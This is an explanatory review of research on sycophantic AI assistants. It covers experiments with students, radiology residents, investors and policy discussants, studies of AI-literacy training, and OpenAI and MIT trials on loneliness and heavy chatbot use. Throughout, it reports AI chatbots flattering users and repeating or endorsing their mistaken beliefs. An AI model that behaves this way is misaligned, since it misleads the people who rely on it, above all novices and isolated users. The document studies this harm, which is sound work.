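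Only seven of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots related to flattery. Twelve noticed no difference, and five mentioned other differences, such as tone or formatting. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought they had done worse with the flattering chatbot because their questions were uninformed. Students also rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable.

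The experiment included no experts, so it shows that flattery harmed novices but not whether it harmed them more than it would have harmed experienced engineers. The researchers also didn't test whether the less knowledgeable students were harmed more than the others. They used scores on the basic questions only as a control. Those scores did not predict which students noticed the flattery, but this is a weak test because only seven students noticed it.

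The only trait Bo and colleagues tested as a moderator of the effect on beliefs was how often students used AI chatbots. They estimated that flattery lowered the final belief score by about 22 points among less frequent users and by about 4 among more frequent ones. This result is weaker than it looks because the published equation has no separate term for frequency of use, so the same difference could appear if frequent users learned more from both chatbots. They also report a *p*-value below 0.02, but their estimate and its standard error imply one close to 0.05.

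The researchers concede that their chatbots may exaggerate the effect of flattery in ordinary use. The list of misconceptions made the candid chatbot correct students more than a normal assistant would, and the researchers encouraged students to begin with their own theories. In pilot sessions, the two chatbots behaved much alike when students asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code". A complete beginner may have no theory to offer and so may ask this kind of question. The people most exposed to false agreement could therefore be those who know enough to form a theory but not enough to see that it is wrong.

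### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The comparison is more direct in medicine, where researchers can give the same wrong advice to doctors with different amounts of training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents, doctors training to interpret medical images. Ten were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

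The residents read 15 written descriptions of invented breast-imaging cases. Each came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was either right or wrong by at least 33 percentage points, and the residents chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. Every case had one version with a right estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one of the two.

Dratsch and colleagues ran an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

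| Experiment | Doctors | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

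Less experienced doctors lost more accuracy in both experiments, but the amount of protection that experience gave differed. Atman's advanced residents were barely affected, while Dratsch's most experienced readers lost almost half of their accuracy. Atman and colleagues had only ten people in each group, and their residents read written case summaries rather than interpreting images. The wrong estimates may also have been easier to spot. On a scale from 1 to 5, advanced residents typically rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1, and early-stage residents at 3.

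Reviews of medical research also suggest that people with less expertise are more easily misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, non-specialists and resident doctors may benefit from AI assistance while also being more prone to accept it uncritically.

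These medical experiments varied the accuracy of the advice but not its sycophancy. In Atman's study, the residents saw the AI's estimate along with the case, before they had given an opinion for the AI to agree with. The results support one step in the novice's cycle, the failure to notice that a reply is wrong. They don't show what happens when the wrong reply matches the doctor's own opinion.

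### Knowledge as a source of feedback

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) similarly reports that people with less investment expertise moved further towards an AI's investment advice than people with more. The experiment also varied how the AI personalised its style and its use of context, and expertise did not reliably change the effect of either.

Knowledge might protect people partly by letting them recognize when advice has been bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students this information directly. They asked hard two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and students in the first experiment answered only 49% correctly, no better than guessing. Students then discussed some of the questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time.

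When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that was always right went on to persuade them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the one that was always wrong. When students did not learn the answer, the adviser that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%, so the bad adviser was at least as persuasive as the good one. A person who knows the subject can check some of the answers without help, but a novice often has to wait to see whether the advice was good, and may never find out.

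The advisers in these experiments argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, often against the student's own, so the results concern persuasion more than sycophancy. Still, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Students who were confident in their first answer were harder to persuade, but that confidence would not protect them from an assistant that agrees with them.

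### Tasks that people can manage alone

If flattery is dangerous mainly when people lack knowledge, it should do less damage in tasks that need none. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one OpenAI model in such tasks: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one mildly flattering, one strongly flattering, and one with no special instructions. On a separate set of factual questions, with a simulated user pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time and the strongly flattering one 9%.

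In the first study, 200 people discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, chosen because they required no specialist knowledge. People changed their stated opinion in 36% to 39% of discussions, with no reliable difference between versions of the AI. They finished less confident than they began in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% of those with the ordinary version. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying to talk to.

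In the second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with the AI's feedback. Drafts improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and final quality did not differ reliably between versions.

Naveed and Fain's participants rated their familiarity with each policy topic, and 64% of the email writers called their English advanced. But the researchers used familiarity only as a control and report no test of whether familiarity, command of English or experience with AI changed the effect of flattery. The contrast with Bo's students, who were working at the edge of their knowledge, fits the idea that flattery does more harm to people who know less. The contrast is only suggestive, though, because the experiments used different models and tasks, and Naveed and Fain say that the emails may have been too easy to reveal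 a difference.

A novice may also gain from an assistant that flatters, provided that it tells them something new. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money or forecasting the stock market, and recorded each person's initial leaning before some of them consulted an AI. The ordinary AI was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet people who consulted it moved away from their initial leaning on average, and in tasks with a correct answer they became slightly more accurate (by 0.12 standard deviations).

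A version instructed to be more sycophantic cancelled most of the movement but did not push people further towards their first leaning than having no AI at all. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the ordinary AI supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. Bo's flattering chatbot could not do this because it was instructed not to offer any other view. These results make the novice's cycle look less inevitable with ordinary assistants, although the people who knew least could still have lost out even if people gained on average.

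### How experts go wrong

An agreeable assistant might also entrench experts' mistakes. Experts may state their views more confidently, which gives a flattering assistant a clearer position to agree with, and they may then treat its agreement as a second opinion. People with a good record may also find it easier to believe praise for being clever. Rathje and colleagues found that flattering chatbots raised people's opinion of their own intelligence, but that was an average across ordinary participants. In the investment experiment, people with more expertise rated the AI higher on moral trust (*d* = 0.41), even though its advice moved them less.

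Expertise doesn't make people immune to bad advice, as Dratsch's very experienced radiologists show. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model gave too much weight to its suggestions, even wrong ones.

Experts may also be poor at accepting correction. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to discount even good advice, while novices tended to follow even bad advice. Experienced radiologists were more likely than others to ignore correct advice from AI, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

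Experts' habit of distrusting advice that contradicts them helps in experiments where the advice is wrong, because their first reading is usually right. It would not help a radiologist who has misread a scan and asks an assistant that agrees with her, because nothing in the conversation contradicts her.

Stubbornness could also make flattery matter less to experts. If the radiologist would have ignored a correction anyway, she would have been just as wrong with a candid assistant as with a flattering one, and an experiment would show little effect of flattery on her. To find out which happens, researchers would have to randomly assign experts to more and less agreeable assistants, which none of the experiments on experts described here did.

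### Knowing little and starting out wrong

Novices start out wrong more often than experts, and flattery mostly harms people who start out wrong. Flattery could therefore harm novices more even if they are no more susceptible to it. In an example with invented numbers, a novice and an expert each ask an assistant 100 questions. A candid assistant corrects 80% of either person's mistakes, and a flattering one corrects none.

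| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the start | 50 | 10 |
| Still wrong after a candid assistant | 10 | 2 |
| Still wrong after a flattering assistant | 50 | 10 |
| Errors due to flattery | 40 | 8 |

Flattery leaves the novice with five times as many extra errors as the expert, but the extra errors equal 80% of each person's mistakes, so a mistaken belief is equally vulnerable for both. If the expert caught half of her own mistakes even while the assistant praised them, flattery would leave her with three extra errors instead of eight, or 30% of her mistakes. The novice would be more susceptible in the strict sense only if the expert caught some of her own mistakes in this way.

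To tell these cases apart, researchers need to record what people believe before they consult the assistant, then compare novices and experts who hold the same wrong belief. Bo and colleagues recorded people's beliefs first, so they could show that the difference between their chatbots lay in beliefs that were wrong to begin with. Jones and colleagues had each student discuss some questions they had answered correctly and some they had got wrong, so every student started with a similar mix. The same method would work with experts.

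People are also experts in only some subjects. A cardiologist who would spot a bad answer about heart drugs may know nothing about tenancy law, and may be as wrong as any other tenant when she asks an assistant whether she can withhold her rent.

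## Whether understanding AI protects people

AI literacy is appealing because it can help on any subject. A cardiologist with a question about her rent cannot learn tenancy law in an evening, but she may not have to if she knows that assistants tend to agree with their users and allows for that.

Suppose a tenant's boiler has broken and she believes she can stop paying rent until the landlord fixes it. Asking "When may a tenant lawfully withhold rent, and what can go wrong?" gives an assistant less to agree with than "I'm right to withhold my rent, aren't I?" She could also treat its agreement as weak evidence, unlike the rational user in Batista and Griffiths's model, and check the answer with a tenants' advice service before she stops paying.

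These habits protect her in different ways. Asking a neutral question reduces her exposure to flattery. Discounting the reply makes her less susceptible in the strict sense, and checking it limits the harm if she believes it anyway. A course in AI literacy might teach only one of these habits.

A user who knows that assistants flatter people still can't be sure whether a particular reply is flattery, because an honest assistant would also agree with her if she were right. Most of the machine learning students in Bo and colleagues' experiment missed the flattery, although they probably knew more than the average person about how such systems work.

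People may accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, which psychologists call the third-person effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people that tested a banner saying the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair a quarrel.

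Familiarity with AI could even make people more susceptible if it leads them to trust AI more. Frequent users may also be more enthusiastic about AI, and in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery swayed enthusiasts more than others.

### How researchers measure AI literacy

The most direct measure of how well people understand AI is a test with right and wrong answers, but many researchers ask people to rate their own understanding instead. Others use a stand-in, such as how often people use AI or how many AI systems they have heard of, which Cheng and colleagues used. These stand-ins are quick and don't depend on people's opinion of their own ability. But someone can talk to an assistant daily for a year without learning that it tends to agree with them, and someone who has heard of ten systems may just read a lot of technology news.

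In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) used two of these measures in one experiment. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Participants decided whether to approve a budget for the project's risks, as experts had recommended. They then talked to an assistant that gave prepared arguments against the experts' view, and decided again. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it.

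Participants rated their familiarity with seven AI-related items from 1 to 5. Those who gave higher ratings relied more on the assistant, in that they were more likely to end up rejecting the budget, as its arguments implied they should. But they trusted its competence less. Frequent chatbot users trusted the assistant more, but frequency of use had no reliable link with the final decision.

Yazan and colleagues point out that earlier research using an objective test of AI literacy found instead that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. They suggest that their own measure may partly reflect confidence, and that knowledgeable people may have followed the advice strategically without thinking highly of the assistant, but they tested neither explanation.

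A little algebra shows how confidence could reverse the result. Suppose a self-rating is the sum of what a person really knows and how confident they feel. Each point of knowledge lowers their reliance on AI by *a*, and each point of confidence raises it by *b*. If knowledge and confidence vary independently of each other, a researcher who plots reliance against self-ratings will find a line with this slope:

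$$\text{slope} = \frac{b\,\sigma_c^2 - a\,\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_k^2 + \sigma_c^2}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the variances of knowledge and confidence across people. If *a* and *b* are both 0.3, an accurate test of knowledge would give a slope of −0.3, meaning that knowledge protects people. If the two variances are equal, the self-rating gives a slope of zero. If the variance of confidence is twice that of knowledge, the slope is +0.1, and literacy appears to make people more reliant even though knowledge still protects them.

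A French classroom experiment shows how far self-ratings can differ from behaviour. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave some pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with practice in judging and revising questions. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who had not solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed.

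Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, while other pupils accepted 66.7%. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for other pupils. Their final answers averaged slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. No single part of a questionnaire on their attitudes to AI, trust in it and sense of how well they knew it changed reliably after the workshop, so the questionnaire alone would have shown little sign of an effect. Questionnaire scores had almost no correlation with performance on the science problems (0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

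The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop did not cover detecting sycophancy, and the questionnaire measured attitudes as much as knowledge.

| Measure | Who used it | Result | About sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective test | Earlier research cited by Yazan and colleagues | People who knew less were more receptive to AI | No |
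| Rated familiarity with AI-related items | Yazan and colleagues | Higher ratings went with more reliance and less trust in competence | No |
| Questionnaire on attitudes and perceived knowledge | Clerc and colleagues | No link with performance | No |
| Frequency of use | Yazan and colleagues | Frequent users trusted the assistant more | No |
| Frequency of use | Bo and colleagues | Flattery may have harmed frequent users less | Yes |
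| Number of AI systems heard of | Cheng and colleagues | No detectable change in flattery's effect | Yes |

The two rows about sycophancy use proxies for AI literacy, so they don't show whether people who would do well on a test of AI knowledge respond less to flattery.

### Feeling knowledgeable and being overconfident

Some researchers think that people who consider themselves AI-literate judge their own work with AI less accurately than others do. The main evidence comes from *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*. Futurism's *Mind Games* presents its findings as a warning about AI-literate people. In the first of the paper's two experiments, 246 people in the United States worked on 20 logic problems of the kind used in law school admissions, with ChatGPT's help. They averaged 13 correct answers, compared with about 9.5 for people who had done the same problems without AI in earlier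 research. But on average they thought they had got 16.5 right.

At the end, participants rated their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical skill with it on a 31-item scale. The researchers compared these ratings with how much each person had overestimated their score. They repeated the experiment with 245 more ChatGPT users, promising them extra money for accurate estimates of their scores.

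| Self-rated ability | Correlation with overestimation, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Practical application | 0.05 | 0.09 |

People who rated their AI literacy higher tended to judge their own performance less accurately, but the link was weak. Technical understanding was the only part of literacy that correlated reliably with worse self-assessment in both experiments. Someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding overestimated their score by about 0.7 problems more than the average participant, who overestimated by nearly four. People who rated themselves as good critics of AI did no better than others on the problems.

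The results don't establish that AI literacy causes overconfidence, although the senior researcher, Robin Welsch, said in a press statement quoted by Futurism that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Participants rated their literacy after the problems, so those who felt they had done well may have rated themselves higher. The researchers also didn't give the literacy scale to the people in the second experiment who worked without AI. People who rate their technical understanding highly may well overestimate themselves on any test, with or without ChatGPT.

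Still, even a weak link matters if it affects whether people check an assistant's answers, because someone who is sure they can spot a bad one has less reason to check.

### Short lessons about AI

Experiments that randomly assign lessons test cause and effect better than surveys do. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school one of two texts. The control text briefly introduced ChatGPT. The other also explained how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, and took about four minutes to read.

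Students then attempted eight maths puzzles, each shown with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and half of the solutions were wrong. For each puzzle, students could use ChatGPT's answer or choose another. In one puzzle, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams before giving a wrong answer, and 19 of the 36 students accepted that answer.

| | Control text | Literacy text |
|---|---|---|
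| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected correct advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Across eight puzzles, students given the literacy text accepted an average of about 0.3 fewer wrong answers and rejected about 0.7 more correct ones. Only the increase in rejected correct answers was statistically significant.

The experiment was too small to support the title's firm claim that the lesson doesn't reduce over-reliance. Based on the published test, the lesson could plausibly have lowered students' acceptance of wrong advice by as much as about 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as about 13. Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made students distrust ChatGPT in general, because general distrust should also have led them to reject more of the wrong answers. But the students did reject slightly more of them, and the sample was small, so general distrust remains a possible explanation.

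The Estonian students who read the literacy text thought they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they made no better use of its advice. The French pupils did change their behavior, but their self-ratings did not reliably change. The French workshop was much longer and included practice, which may be why it had more effect. But the tasks also differed, since the Estonian students could not ask ChatGPT anything.

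Puppart and Aru review earlier studies with more encouraging results. In one, clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely than those who were "extremely familiar" to choose a treatment in line with an AI's recommendation. In another, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice. However, the clinicians rated their own familiarity, and those who knew machine learning well may have differed from the rest in other ways.

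A lesson can also teach people to be careful about particular uses. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested this in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, a trial with about 600 Australian adults without university education. Participants saw an animation, a set of images or neither, and then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions. For riskier questions, the average rating on a five-point scale was 3.12 without a lesson, 2.69 with the images and 2.42 with the animation. The lessons had no detectable effect on willingness to ask lower-risk questions. People who saw them also knew more about ChatGPT and trusted it less. The researchers measured only what people intended to do.

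Urging people to be sceptical in general seems less useful. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave participants AI advice on classifying geometric shapes and lowered its quality during the experiment. Calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*.

These lessons concern ordinary mistakes, which can look odd even to a reader who doesn't know the right answer. A negative weight, for example, is a clue if the student stops to think about it. When an assistant repeats a user's own mistake, the reply may contain no such clue, because the user already finds the mistake reasonable. Users who distrust assistants in general might also ignore one that was right to agree with them or correct them.

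### Teaching people to resist flattery

Few researchers have studied AI literacy and sycophancy together. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) did so in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots and whose average age was 50. Participants worked on four survival puzzles. In such puzzles, people typically imagine being stranded somewhere dangerous and rank objects by how much each would help them survive, and their ranking can be compared with one made by experts.

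For each puzzle, participants first made their own ranking. They then discussed it with GPT-4o for as many turns as they liked and submitted a final ranking. The researchers did not give GPT-4o the experts' ranking.

Participants did two puzzles before the training and two after it. Everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that warned about sycophancy. The 28 people in the control group then watched a video with five general tips for writing clear requests. The other 32 learned more about how an assistant's agreement and their own biases can mislead them, along with five strategies against sycophancy, including leaving their own assumptions out of a question, asking the assistant for critical evaluation and requesting evidence.

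The researchers scored rankings with a measure called NDCG@6, which compares the first six items with the experts' ranking and gives most weight to the top places. In its usual form it is

$$\text{NDCG@6} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{v_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $v_i$ is the value that the experts' ranking gives to the item in place *i*, and *Z* is the total for a perfect ranking, so that a perfect ranking scores 1. An item in first place counts in full, one in second place counts 63% and one in sixth place only 36%. The researchers scored the assistant's advice in the same way, using another language model to extract its recommended ranking from each conversation. They checked a tenth of these by hand and found no systematic errors.

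People who started with worse rankings got worse advice. If one person's first ranking scored 0.10 lower than another's, the assistant's recommendation to the first person scored about 0.05 lower. Participants' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that were not in the experts' list. For every four additional wrong items in a person's first ranking, the assistant's list contained about one more wrong item.

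With the overall overlap between the two lists held constant, advice that repeated all of a user's wrong items scored about 0.39 lower than advice that repeated none, and the user's final ranking scored about 0.09 lower. So people's errors passed into the advice, which then seems to have done less to correct them.

Some of this may not be flattery. A hard puzzle could lead both the person and GPT-4o to make mistakes, and the researchers don't report what GPT-4o recommended when it had not been given the user's views. They also suggest that a language model may reuse an item only because it is prominent in the conversation. Either way, the user gets back a version of their own opinion that looks like an independent one.

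The results of the training were mixed:

| Outcome | Effect of the anti-sycophancy training, compared with general tips |
|---|---|
| Assistant repeated the user's wrong items | No detectable change |
| Assistant put a wrong item in the same place as the user had | Odds about 74% lower |
| Order of shared wrong items matched the user's | Less closely than before |
| Accuracy of the user's final ranking | No detectable change |

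If the assistant would otherwise have copied the position of a wrong item half the time, a 74% reduction in the odds means it would do so about a fifth of the time. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 91%. Before the training, the assistant's ordering of wrong items had matched the users' more closely in the anti-sycophancy group, so some of the later drop in matching may be a return to a more typical level.

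Koyuturk and colleagues say in their summary that the training improved the assistant's advice. In their published tests, the assistant copied the position of errors less often, but the researchers report no rise in the score for the advice itself. Moving a wrong item from second place to fourth doesn't correct it, and it may still keep a useful item out of the list.

Everyone in the experiment saw the general video, so there was no untrained group to show whether that video helped. All the participants were novices, so the experiment also can't show whether people who already understand AI are less susceptible to flattery. The training seems to have changed how the assistant replied, and so people's exposure to flattery. To find out whether it also made people harder to sway, researchers would have to show identical flattering replies to trained and untrained people.

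The strategies also suit some conversations better than others. Someone who wants the best ranking of survival gear benefits from hiding their first guess and asking for criticism. Someone describing a quarrel has a harder time leaving out their own view, and someone seeking comfort from an assistant may not want criticism at all.

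## The case that lonely people and heavy users are affected most

A lonely person who asks an assistant about a quarrel may have nobody else to tell her that she was partly to blame. If she talks to it every evening, she also gets more flattery than most users. Its sympathy may also influence her more than it would someone with close friends, because she gets little elsewhere. Only that stronger reaction would make her more susceptible in the strict sense.

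Researchers have mostly studied how chatbots affect loneliness and dependence without isolating the effect of flattery. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two linked studies. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) adds an analysis of how people use ChatGPT in ordinary life.

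### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In the trial, 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Some people typed, some spoke to a voice with a professional manner, and some spoke to a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. A third of the participants chose their own topics. The others received a new prompt each day, either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

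The researchers measured four outcomes with questionnaires:

| Outcome | Scale | What it measures | Average at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Feeling alone or isolated, however much company a person has | 2.22 |
| Socialising | 0 to 5 | Contact with family and friends | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | Distress at being without the chatbot and a sense of needing it | 1.45 |
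| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | Excessive or compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life | 1.20 |

They took the first reading of dependence and problematic use after a week, since nobody can depend on a chatbot they haven't yet used.

By the end, people who had spoken to either voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who had typed. They were also less dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 points with the professional voice and 0.11 with the engaging one. People given personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own, but 0.06 points less dependent. These differences are small. Loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77, so a difference of 0.04 points is about 0.05 standard deviations.

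Even these results don't rest purely on random assignment, because the researchers adjusted for how long each person talked, which the type of chatbot affected. Suppose Mia, who has the engaging voice, and Tom, who types, each chat for five minutes a day. The engaging-voice group averaged 6.2 minutes and the text group 4.4, so Mia is a light user for her group and Tom a fairly heavy one for his. If people who rely on chatbots tend to talk longer, Tom probably relies on them more than Mia does. Comparing the two would then make the voice look safer than it is.

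The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain why participants became slightly less lonely and saw a little less of other people over the month. Phang and colleagues add that about three in five of the 2,539 people who joined did not complete the trial, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

### How much people chose to talk

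Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. The researchers did not assign these amounts. People who talked for longer ended the month lonelier and saw less of other people, after allowing for starting scores. Longer use was also associated with more problematic use and, most strongly, with more emotional dependence.

Several traits and attitudes also went with worse outcomes:

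| Trait or attitude | What went with it at the end of the month | When the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger tendency to become attached to other people | More loneliness (0.11) | Before the trial |
| Tendency to avoid one's own emotions | More loneliness (0.07) | Before the trial |
| Earlier use of companion chatbots | More dependence (0.12) and problematic use (0.04) | Before the trial |
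| Trust in the chatbot | More dependence (0.13) and problematic use (0.05) | After the trial |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend | Less socialising (−0.04) and more dependence (0.04) | After the trial |

Fang and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. People who attach strongly to others may become lonelier in any given month, with or without a chatbot, and the trial can't rule this out because it had no comparison group. So the trial shows that attachment predicts loneliness, but not that it is a moderator. Trust is even harder to interpret, because trusting people may come to depend on a chatbot, but people who have come to depend on it may also say that they trust it.

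Starting loneliness was by far the best predictor of final loneliness, with a coefficient of 0.88. Someone who began one point lonelier than average ended, on average, 0.88 points lonelier than average. So lonely people were still lonely after a month with ChatGPT, but the gap between them and everyone else narrowed slightly. Some of that narrowing is probably regression to the mean, because unusually high scores are partly due to chance and tend to be closer to average the second time.

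The researchers also tested whether the type of chatbot mattered more to people who started out worse off. People who were already more dependent after the first week ended less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. People whose use was already more problematic ended worse with impersonal topics than with topics of their own choice. The main results include no such pattern for people who started out lonely.

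### A small group of very heavy users

Phang and colleagues used a language model to label more than three million real ChatGPT conversations for emotional signs such as loneliness, vulnerability, dependence on the assistant or affection towards it. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak to ChatGPT, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among the thousand people sending the most voice messages on at least one day.

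Power users showed every kind of emotional sign more often than the random sample, but the signs were rare even among them. The researchers ranked about 6,000 power users by how often each sign appeared. For most signs, most users showed it in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Each sign had its own ranking, so the top tenth for loneliness may not be the same people as the top tenth for affection.

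This affective use, meaning use for emotional support, companionship or personal conversation, therefore seems to be concentrated in a small part of an already unusual group. It makes up little of ordinary use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages.

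Phang and colleagues also followed power users over about three months. Most showed emotional signs at a steady or falling rate, but a small number showed them increasingly often. It is unclear from the data whether the assistant encouraged the increase or something had happened in those people's lives.

The trial found a similar pattern among its heaviest users. When the researchers divided participants into tenths by total time spent, the heaviest users showed a clear drop in socialising and clear increases in dependence and problematic use. People who were lonelier at the start also showed more signs of emotion in their conversations.

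Neither study varied sycophancy. Everyone in the trial used the same underlying model, and the researchers changed only how people talked to it, its manner and the topics. The results can show who is likely to receive a lot of flattery, but not who is most swayed by a given amount. If ChatGPT flattered everyone at the same rate, the heaviest user in the trial would have received about five times as much flattery as the average participant.

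In the trial, the chatbot validated users' feelings in about 15% of its typed messages, 11% of those in the engaging voice and 9% of those in the professional voice. The people who typed also did slightly worse on loneliness and dependence. But the typed messages reminded people of the value of human company more often than the spoken ones did, and validating a feeling isn't necessarily flattery. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which did vary sycophancy, people with weaker social networks did not react more strongly than others.

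### Whether loneliness or use comes first

Heavy users could be lonelier because lonely people seek out chatbots, because chatbots take the place of company, or for both reasons. A simple model shows how these possibilities differ. Let *L* be a person's loneliness and *U* their use of a chatbot, each measured in standard deviations from the average:

$$L_{\text{next month}} = 0.8\,L + b\,U \qquad\qquad U_{\text{next month}} = 0.8\,U + d\,L$$

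The 0.8 means that both loneliness and heavy use fade if nothing sustains them. The number *b* is how much use adds to loneliness, and *d* is how much loneliness adds to use. Suppose Rosa starts one standard deviation lonelier than average, with average use, and *d* is 0.1. The table uses these invented numbers.

| Rosa's loneliness | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
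| Use has no effect on loneliness (*b* = 0) | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Use adds to loneliness (*b* = 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

In both cases Rosa uses the chatbot more than average for the whole year and becomes less lonely. But in the bottom row she ends the year about twice as lonely as she would have been without the chatbot's effect. A researcher who compared only her scores before and after might miss this and conclude that the chatbot had helped, or at least had done no harm. With these figures, the vicious circle slows Rosa's recovery but doesn't prevent it. Her loneliness would grow without limit only if the product of *b* and *d* were above 0.04, for example if both were larger than 0.2.

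A survey at one point in time can't separate *b* from *d*. There is reasonable evidence that *d* is above zero, meaning lonely people use chatbots more or use them differently. In the ChatGPT trial, people who saw less of others at the start later spent more time talking to the chatbot, but the correlation was only −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use.

Voice conversations are a clearer example of people choosing a chatbot to suit their needs. On the open platform, signs of emotion appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. In the trial, where researchers assigned people to speak or type, the typed conversations contained the most signs of emotion. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice, which would explain why voice appears to encourage such conversations.

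Companion chatbots, which people use for company and role play, attract some users for the same reason. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 237 of them also shared their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the research on 4 August 2026, according to El Cronista's Spanish-language news report *Hablar de los problemas personales con la IA*.

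About 12% of these users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, although 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to give companionship as their main reason, and they disclosed more about themselves, but they did not use the service detectably more intensively.

People who said they used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (a coefficient of −0.48), and the difference was larger among those who used the chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot to them. When the researchers instead classified people by how they described their relationship with the chatbot, companionship was still associated with lower well-being, but neither intensity nor disclosure reliably changed the size of the difference.

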